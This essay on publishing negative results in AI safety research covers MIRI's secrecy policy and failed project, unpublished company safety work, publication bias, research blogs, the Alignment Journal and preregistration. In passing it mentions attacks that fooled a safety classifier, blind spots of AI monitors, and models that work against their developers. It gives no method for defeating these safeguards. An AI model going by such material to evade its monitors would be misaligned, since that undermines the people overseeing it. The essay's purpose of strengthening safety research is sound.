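In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, announced that its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness in AI research.

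Soares feared that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. He used two ideas from mathematics to illustrate the uncertainty about whether it would. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so if a length is between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root is between about 1.97 and 2.03. This protects people from hidden rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventors could safely have shared it with everyone. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, even though it cannot do so itself.

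MIRI did not know which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and Soares thought it could take many years to find out. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. But he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

He also thought that secrecy would help researchers think. Some at MIRI had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. These were informal reports from people who favoured the policy, but the effect is plausible, and it would matter a lot if the avoided ideas included the most important ones.

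Finally, Soares expected outsiders to gain little from MIRI's unfinished work. He compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Explaining half-formed ideas would take time that MIRI could spend improving them.

Soares also expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors, and to slow the progress of other researchers, who would not have its results. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial but that the policy would still speed up MIRI's own work overall.

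### What outsiders learned from the failure

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more briefly that the project had made less concrete progress than MIRI had expected.

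Outsiders could learn that a well-funded group had spent about three years on an alternative to gradient descent and that its strongest supporters had then lost hope, which is some evidence that the problem is hard. But MIRI did not disclose which designs it had tried, how it had tested them or how far each one had got. By Soares's own account the project was inconclusive, since he could not rule out poor execution, and nobody outside MIRI could examine the work to reach a firmer view.

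The missing details matter because without them readers can't tell which ideas failed. Suppose there are ten ideas for such an alternative, each with a 30% chance of being workable, and MIRI tried three without success. In the earlier example, a failed attempt of unknown quality lowered an idea's chance from 30% to 20%. If MIRI names the three ideas, readers can lower their estimates for those three to 20% and leave the other seven at 30%. If it doesn't, readers can only lower all ten to 27%, which will hardly change anyone's plans.

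A later MIRI strategy update repeated the statement about the failure without adding technical details. MIRI had kept supporting the project on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then made policy and communications its priorities.

The difficulty raising money that Soares predicted had not become serious by the end of 2020. While the policy was in force, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a $7,703,750 grant to MIRI, basing the amount on a committee's combined judgments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser, partly because it had already received so much support.

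That was convenient for MIRI, but it also shows how little outside pressure a secret project may face. Donors could not have told from published work alone whether the project was going well or going nowhere. MIRI's leaders deserve credit for announcing the failure plainly when few people could have found out otherwise. Under the same policy, less candid leaders could have kept the project going with little risk of being found out.

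### When a failed method is dangerous

Soares's argument was mainly about ideas that work. Even by his standards, most of the failures described in earlier sections would have been harmless to publish. Nobody can build a more powerful model by knowing that short debates don't help hurried readers, or that a simple probe detects harmful prompts better than a sparse autoencoder.

Publishing a failure is more dangerous if it shows how to defeat a safeguard that people rely on. The passages that fooled Redwood's injury classifier were harmless because the classifier protected nobody. If it had been screening a public chatbot for instructions on making weapons, similar examples would have helped people get those instructions. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) similarly consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish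 but think some research on attacks is safer to withhold. However, a company can report how often a safeguard failed without printing the attacks that worked, and it can release more once it has replaced the safeguard.

Some methods fail at their safety goal but make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful. If a team tries to make a model honest and finds only that its method makes the model better at long tasks, the result is disappointing for safety but could be useful to a competitor.

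Failures with good explanations are the hardest case, because an explanation that helps safety researchers repair a method can also help others repair it for other purposes. The 1994 explanation of why recurrent networks failed helped other researchers design better networks, which advanced what AI could do. If MIRI's project failed because of one slow step, a paper identifying that step might have led someone else to remove it.

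This is the best argument for MIRI's continued silence, especially since some of its staff still hoped to rescue the work. But outsiders can't tell whether the project came close enough to success for the danger to be real. In 2018 Soares wrote that the algorithms MIRI was studying would not be sorting pictures of cats "anytime soon".

Reporting a failure, even without explaining it, can also help people who are trying to make AI more powerful avoid an approach that doesn't work. The effect was probably small in MIRI's case, since nearly everyone else was already using gradient descent. It would be larger if a company were choosing between two designs and a safety team's failure ruled one out.

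Whether such risks justify silence depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. Suppose a write-up would save other safety researchers six months of work but has a 1% chance of speeding up dangerous research. Publishing it is worthwhile if the speedup would do less harm than losing 600 months of safety work. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to 60 months. Few people could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance for a new theory of how to build AI, so MIRI's caution was defensible. The chance is surely far below 1% for a write-up of a failed steering vector.

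A group could instead decide project by project. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* tells staff to mark each project as secret, private or public. It also points out that secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, and they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is only 21%. The drawback of deciding case by case is that if a laboratory publishes its failures in every area but one, outsiders may guess that it has found something there, which they could not do under MIRI's general rule.

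The other argument, about freedom to think, justifies privacy during a project much more than after it. Participants in MIRI's closed retreats could still share an idea outside the group after a long process and with everyone's support. Researchers could therefore work in private and decide together at the end which failures to describe. But people who have just given up on a project have little reason to make that effort.

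### Unpublished safety research at the companies

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, of which 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability. One was about building models with deliberate flaws to study them, and none was about limiting the damage from a model that works against its developers.

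This record is now more than two years old, and even for the period it covers, it does not show how much research the companies did. A company with no papers on a subject may have done no work on it, tried something that failed, or succeeded and not published the result. Delaney and colleagues say that leaving out unpublished work is a potentially significant limitation. They partly compensated by asking which kinds of research the companies had a reason to do anyway, whether to improve their reputation, satisfy regulators or make their products more useful.

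Most of the direct evidence about unpublished work comes from current and former employees. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several of their accounts. Its author is confident that the companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. He had mainly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its research on risks to humanity's survival. Both could be right, since they were describing different research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance in several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. Gao had not met such resistance, but he later acknowledged that his experience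 might be unusual. An unnamed former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution.

According to the essay, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers now had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. It is unclear how many safety papers these rules affect. They did not block every unflattering result, since the team that built steering vectors for Gemini published its largely negative findings the same year.

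An unnamed researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but it did not publish everything. The author got the impression that Anthropic weighed the benefits of each release against the commercial drawbacks and the risk of harmful uses, and leaned towards publishing. More recently, another researcher there said that staff were largely free to publish, but teams often weighed how useful the research would be against the effort of publishing it.

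The essay's author thinks ordinary reasons explain most of the unpublished work. Researchers are busy, their employers reward them for improving products, and many useful improvements seem too small for a paper, although some could appear as short posts on company blogs. The author also suggests reasons a company might hoard good research. It may want to be known as the only safe developer, or to have a head start if governments tighten the rules. It may also have found a technique that works but costs too much to use, and expect criticism if people learn about it.

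The essay cites some evidence of such hoarding in another industry. In interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and a reason not to share crash data. AI companies may behave the same way, but the interviews cannot show that they do.

AI companies are likely to withhold a larger share of their negative results than of their positive ones. A company may want to keep a successful safety method from its competitors, but it can also earn praise by publishing it. Publishing a failed method brings little praise, and if the company tested the method on its own product, the paper may reveal a weakness that customers didn't know about.

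### Why a record of successes misleads

Publication bias can fill a field with false findings, but a company's publications can mislead readers even if every finding in them is true.

Suppose a company tests 40 safety methods, of which 10 succeed and 30 fail, and it publishes nine of the successes and three of the failures. All 12 papers are accurate, but readers may conclude from them that such methods work 75% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

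Readers could correct for this if they knew how much more likely the company was to publish a success than a failure. In the example, it published 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures, so a success was nine times as likely to appear. Dividing the published ratio of three successes per failure by nine gives the true ratio of one success for every three failures. But outsiders rarely know what number to divide by, and it probably differs between companies. A company that publishes most of its failures may therefore look worse at safety than a competitor that has more failures and hides them.

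By this measure, a few accurate reports of success can mislead people more than complete silence. MIRI's secrecy left outsiders ignorant without giving them a false success rate. MIRI also warned readers that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and companies could easily do the same.

A rule against publishing problems without solutions would also distort the record, because every danger the company described would come with a remedy. Such a rule would have blocked Barnes and Christiano's account of obfuscated arguments, and outsiders would have had no chance to work on the problem.

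### Promises to share

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) committed the company to sharing its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". OpenAI also said it wanted to be transparent about how well its techniques worked in practice and to document how they could succeed or why they would fail, which includes negative results. But the promise sets no deadline and does not say who decides what is safe, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

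The companies have also agreed to share some information with each other. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a March 2025 agreement between Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. From what is public, it does not seem to cover methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. Researchers outside the companies might not learn anything from it.

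Anthropic's 2026 reports on its automated researchers included the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 and the scores of rejected attempts, which is evidence that the company publishes some of its failures. But neither these reports nor any list of a company's papers can show what share of its failures it publishes.

The essay suggests that independent auditors could examine all of a company's safety research in confidence. A company could also publish a yearly count of the safety methods it had tested and how many succeeded, failed or gave no clear answer. In the example above, publishing the figures 10 and 30 would correct the false impression left by the 12 papers without revealing anything about how the methods worked.

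## Lab notebooks, workshops and a journal for unfinished results

Many respondents to the Springer Nature survey did not know where to submit their disappointing results. AI safety researchers often use company blogs and forums, where they can publish a few pages instead of a full paper. Formal venues offer better checking and more credit, but they are slower, and some are only proposals.

### Company notebooks

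Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short, informal updates, and other teams have copied the idea. Anthropic modelled its Alignment Science Blog on them, as a place for research notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication but might help others working on similar problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team began writing progress updates for work that didn't yet meet its "bar for a paper". The team asked readers to treat the contents like an idea from a colleague at a lab meeting, tried to state its confidence in each result, and expected some results to be wrong.

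Much of that first update is too small for a paper but useful to anyone training sparse autoencoders. Some units in an autoencoder never become active, and the usual remedy is to reset them during training, which is called resampling. In a January update, Anthropic had suggested giving these dead units an extra training signal called ghost grads. The DeepMind team tried it, and it did worse than resampling. When the researchers multiplied the signal by the share of units that were dead, it became competitive with resampling, but they saw no compelling reason to switch. They also tried ideas from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one. The team used the same format for its 2025 findings on sparse autoencoders, which reached a much wider audience.

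OpenAI opened its Alignment Research Blog in December 2025. Its introductory post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook, where researchers can post early ideas, small findings and work that is changing too quickly for a full paper. OpenAI wanted to share work it would not otherwise have published, but it also promised "rigorous research contributions", a stronger claim than DeepMind made for its updates.

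Naomi Bashkansky, who had joined OpenAI's alignment team that January, explained why the company needed the blog in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*. She had found more safety research at OpenAI than she expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the main blog, and most researchers there did not use the forum LessWrong. This supports the view that some safety research stays inside companies for ordinary reasons.

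In the discussion below the announcement, a Google DeepMind researcher argued that a separate website mainly attaches the company's brand to the work. The researcher said the brand improves the company's reputation and attracts readers whether or not the research is good, and considered this a drawback for informal work. DeepMind's safety researchers therefore mostly post such work directly on the forums. The concern about branding is reasonable for tentative positive results, which seem more certain under a famous name. It applies less when a company reports that its own method failed, since readers have little reason to suspect it of exaggerating.

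### How much of the content is negative

Seven posts on OpenAI's blog, which are not a random sample, include one that the researchers themselves called negative. Five present a method or finding that worked:

- Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used sparse autoencoders to study the causes of bad behaviour.
- Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described a way to find unknown faults from how users respond to a model.
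- OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* links certain features inside a model to good behaviour.
- Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks.
- LASER, on the front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, is a method for choosing which conversations to examine when testing a model's safety.

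The seventh is an essay by Jakub Pachocki on increasingly capable AI. Some of the positive posts don't fit the idea of a lab notebook very well. Jagadeesh and colleagues released a full paper with theirs, and the post on helpful assistants expands experiments from the appendix of an earlier paper.

OpenAI's post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports what OpenAI called "early negative results". Midtraining comes between a model's first general training and the later training that turns it into an assistant. At this stage, the researchers gave models documents describing AI systems that behave well or badly, to see whether the models would come to behave the same way. Documents about bad behaviour made a model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of the model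 as a chatbot and as an agent, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI hoped the results would encourage more research.

One negative result in six research posts is only weak evidence that OpenAI holds failures back. Even if half of its projects failed and it published the results of every project, six posts chosen at random would include at most one failure about 11% of the time.

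Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists 19 items for the first seven months of 2026. Several concern weaknesses in safety methods, such as the blind spots of AI systems that monitor other AI systems, but no title or one-line summary plainly states that a method fell short of what its authors built it to do. Some of the articles probably do report such failures, since the index gave no sign of the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4. A reader looking for failed methods would have to open each article.

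### One researcher's failed projects

Individuals can publish failures even more informally. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) described three projects from a sabbatical, each in a few paragraphs with links to a longer write-up and code.

The first project tested whether language models multiply numbers by adding their logarithms. The activations contained a direction that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect, so the model may not use it for multiplication. The second measured how many random facts a small model could memorise and found a capacity of about two bits per parameter, which was already a standard result. In the third, a change to a new kind of sparse autoencoder improved reconstruction by 10%, but the author stopped because the features did not seem good enough to justify more time. The author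 needed only one paragraph to report this gain on a proxy metric without a convincing gain on the main goal.

One reader welcomed the list but doubted that the projects were failures, since most failed projects never get as far as a write-up and code. The reader wanted to hear about projects abandoned earlier and about obvious blunders, because newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes. The reader also found that the third project's code was in a private repository.

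Other readers objected to the word "failed", so the next list was titled *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025). It includes an attempt to control how much a model attends to an instruction. People often write important instructions in capital letters, so the author looked for an "uppercase" direction in the model and added it to chosen words. Early results were promising, but on a more advanced model any steering made the model attend less to the text. A second way of finding the direction did no better. DeepMind's steering vectors for Gemini had also become less appealing on a newer model, and a short note like this one could help others see whether that is common.

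The list omitted the author's main work that quarter, a project with Redwood Research, because Redwood has a high bar for publication. Personal lists are therefore likely to cover side projects better than a researcher's main work.

### Workshops and results-blind review

Machine learning conferences host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject, and some of these have invited negative results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) mentions a first workshop on negative results in computer vision in 2017. A workshop gives authors a deadline and an audience, and they can usually revise the paper and publish it elsewhere later. But workshops tend to have weak quality filters and cost a lot to attend, and their papers do not count as formal publications when researchers apply for jobs.

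Gencoglu and colleagues wanted a deeper change. They were worried about researchers who look at their results first and then present an explanation as if they had predicted it. They proposed results-blind review, which has four steps:

1. The researchers submit a hypothesis and a detailed plan for testing it.
2. Reviewers suggest improvements to the plan and decide whether to accept it.
3. The researchers run the experiments.
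4. The journal or conference publishes the paper whatever they find.

Reviewers who judge a study's plan before the experiments begin can't favour positive results, and they can correct a weak test while there is still time. Someone reviewing the plan for DeepMind's steering project might have asked for a second model, or noticed that several answers in the test questions meant the same thing. An ordinary reviewer would see these problems only after the team had paid for the experiments.

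Gencoglu and colleagues accept that their process would not suit every paper, mainly because good reviewers are scarce. It would also be awkward for exploratory work. Redwood's researchers, for example, designed their attack tool partway through the injury project, so under it they would have had to return to the reviewers or depart from the plan. The process better suits projects like the single-turn debate study, where the researchers could specify the judges, time limits and comparisons in advance.

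### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment research, was still being set up in 2026. It had begun inviting submissions of selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run it as managing editors, and a board of eight senior editors decides what to publish. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who both worked on debate, are among its seven advisers. Charitable funders are paying for the first year.

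The journal's policy is that "negative results are in scope and we would like more of them." Its examples are proofs that something is impossible, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the authors can explain why they failed.

However, the editors also want claims that would still matter if a model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They will normally reject without review interpretability findings that lack a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and training techniques judged mainly by performance. The error that Chen, Li and Xun found in the theorem about prover-estimator debate would easily fit this policy, but DeepMind's comparison of steering and prompting on two versions of Gemini probably would not. Most disappointing experiments in AI safety are more like DeepMind's, so many of them will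 still lack a place in the journal.

The journal also requires a paper to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors say it isn't enough that a paper could be useful to someone at some time. This is a sensible way to protect readers' attention, but a report of a failure is often useful only later, when another team considers the same idea.

In an earlier description of its plans, the Alignment Journal proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early, would earn $1,200. The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary for people deciding whether to read the paper. The founders expected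 to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

The reviewer abstract could be especially useful for negative results, because readers learn more from a failed attempt if they know it was competent, and a reviewer could tell them whether it was. Authors write their own abstract, and the reviewer abstract describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. If the authors can't accept the reviewer's wording, they can withdraw the paper.

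The founders tried a simpler version for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at about $850 per paper. They saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts. The first reviews arrived promptly, but later replies were slow. When the founders reported these results, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so the trial does not show whether payment improves reviews. One reviewer's abstract did show the benefit of a second opinion. A paper on general intelligence in AI models states that general capabilities emerge abruptly at a certain model size. The reviewer told readers that the paper does not explain why this happens and that it is unclear how far to trust the model behind it.

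### A preregistration database

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a more ambitious way to prevent publication bias. Researchers would preregister their experiments, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the results. Scher thought automated researchers might one day use the collection to find patterns across thousands of small studies, too many for a person to read. That use is less speculative now that AI agents at Anthropic run and record hundreds of experiments.

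Scher then listed the problems:

- Many of the experiments might be too poor to learn anything from, so someone would have to check their quality. The people best able to do this may have better uses for their time.
- Private research would be missing from the database.
- If the database left out dangerous topics, the gaps might show novices where to look. If it included them, researchers might have promised to publish something harmful, and a registered study that never appeared would itself be a clue.
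- The database would work only if most of the relevant researchers joined.

He noticed that the argument about gaps would count even against any clear map of the field. He still concluded that the database was not a very good idea, given its costs and chances of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers. Grants seem particularly useful because the main obstacle is often that one researcher spends the time and somebody else benefits.

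A reader raised the same question about the planned Alignment Journal, asking whether it would accept experiments based on their design. Riedel gave this a low priority because he expected publication bias to affect theoretical and conceptual work less than psychology or economics. Another reader raised the wider problem of selective reporting, in which companies publicise their successes and safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures.

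Riedel agreed that the problem was real and went beyond journals unfairly rejecting negative results. But he thought a journal could fight it only by requiring preregistration, and authors who disliked the rule could publish elsewhere, so journals would have to act together. He also considered compulsory preregistration too cumbersome for exploratory science, and feasible only for things like late-stage medical trials or a decisive experiment on a contentious question.

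Voluntary preregistration can reduce selective reporting, though one journal cannot stop it. If a company registers eight tests and publishes six, outsiders know that two are missing and can ask about them. Without the register, they would see six results and not know how many others there were. A company could still run private trials first and register only the tests it expected to pass, so the register may not list every test the company ran.

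Some AI safety experiments also resemble a late-stage trial. A team that has developed a method on small models and wants to test it once on a production model can write down the comparison and the result that would count as success in an afternoon. Asking for the same during the earlier weeks of trial and error makes little sense.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Checking before publication | Credit to the author | Finding it later |
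|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog or update | Fast once the company agrees | Usually colleagues | Informal, shared with the company | Uneven, as small results sit inside long posts |
| Personal list | Immediate | None | Informal | Depends on forum and web searches |
| Workshop | Tied to the date of the meeting | Light review | A presentation, but no formal publication | Scattered across events |
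| Results-blind review | Slow, as review comes before the experiment | Thorough review of the plan | A full paper whatever the result | Like any other paper |
| Alignment Journal | Goal of about a month | Paid specialists | A formal, citable paper | Permanent record with a reviewer abstract |
| Preregistration database (proposed) | Plan first, result later | Would need a competence check | Little without a linked journal | One searchable collection |

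Informal posts can get careful review after publication, but this depends on how much attention they attract. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of how it accidentally graded, during training, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The reviewer found that OpenAI's evidence removed most, but not all, of the worry. BorisTheBrave, by contrast, had not expected anyone to read the three failed projects in depth. Small failures by unknown researchers are the least likely to be reviewed, and readers also know the least about how competent those researchers are.

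Researchers can combine these routes. The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a preprint and will consider substantially expanded versions of workshop papers. A team can therefore publish a short note as soon as it stops work, and write a full paper later if it finds a general explanation for the failure. For a result about a particular model, the note is usually enough, because a newer model may be released before peer review is finished.

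### What a useful report contains

The rules of these formats suggest what a short report of a failure should include. Results-blind review starts with the hypothesis and the planned test, so the report should state its main goal and the measurements used as proxies for it. The Alignment Journal asks authors to make serious caveats as prominent as their importance deserves, in the abstract if necessary, so the report should mention a missed goal in its opening lines.

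The report also needs a fair baseline. Gencoglu and colleagues list poorly implemented baselines and extra training data among the common causes of misleading comparisons. Either can make a failed method look like a partial success. Readers need to know how much effort went into both the baseline and the new method.

Readers can judge whether an attempt was competent only if they know what the team tried, how many times, and with how much data. Code helps if they can open it. The Alignment Journal asks reviewers to warn readers when authors have not shared the materials needed to repeat the work.

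A team should state its confidence in each likely cause of failure, as DeepMind's updates do, and separate the causes it tested from those it only suspects. It should also say what would change its conclusion. None of these formats clearly requires this, but it shows the next team which experiment is still worth running.

All of this can fit in a paragraph. For the lie monitor imagined at the beginning, a report with invented figures might read:

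> We tried to build a monitor that catches a chatbot's lies in real use, and we did not succeed. On 2,000 statements we wrote ourselves, the monitor caught 92% of the lies, compared with 85% for a second chatbot that read the conversation. On 500 lies from customer-service chats, the monitor caught 61% and the second chatbot caught 83%, at the same false-alarm rate. We spent about a week tuning each method and tried the monitor on three models. Adding 300 customer-service lies to the monitor's training data raised its catch rate on those chats only from 61% to 66%, so a lack of such examples is probably not the whole explanation, but we did not try adding more. We would return to the idea if a monitor trained on several kinds of conversation beat the second chatbot on a new kind. Our code and data are public.

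The title should name the method and the task, since someone about to try the same thing will search for those words. Scher listed keywords at the top of his post, including "negative results" and "publication bias", for people checking whether anyone had already discussed the idea.
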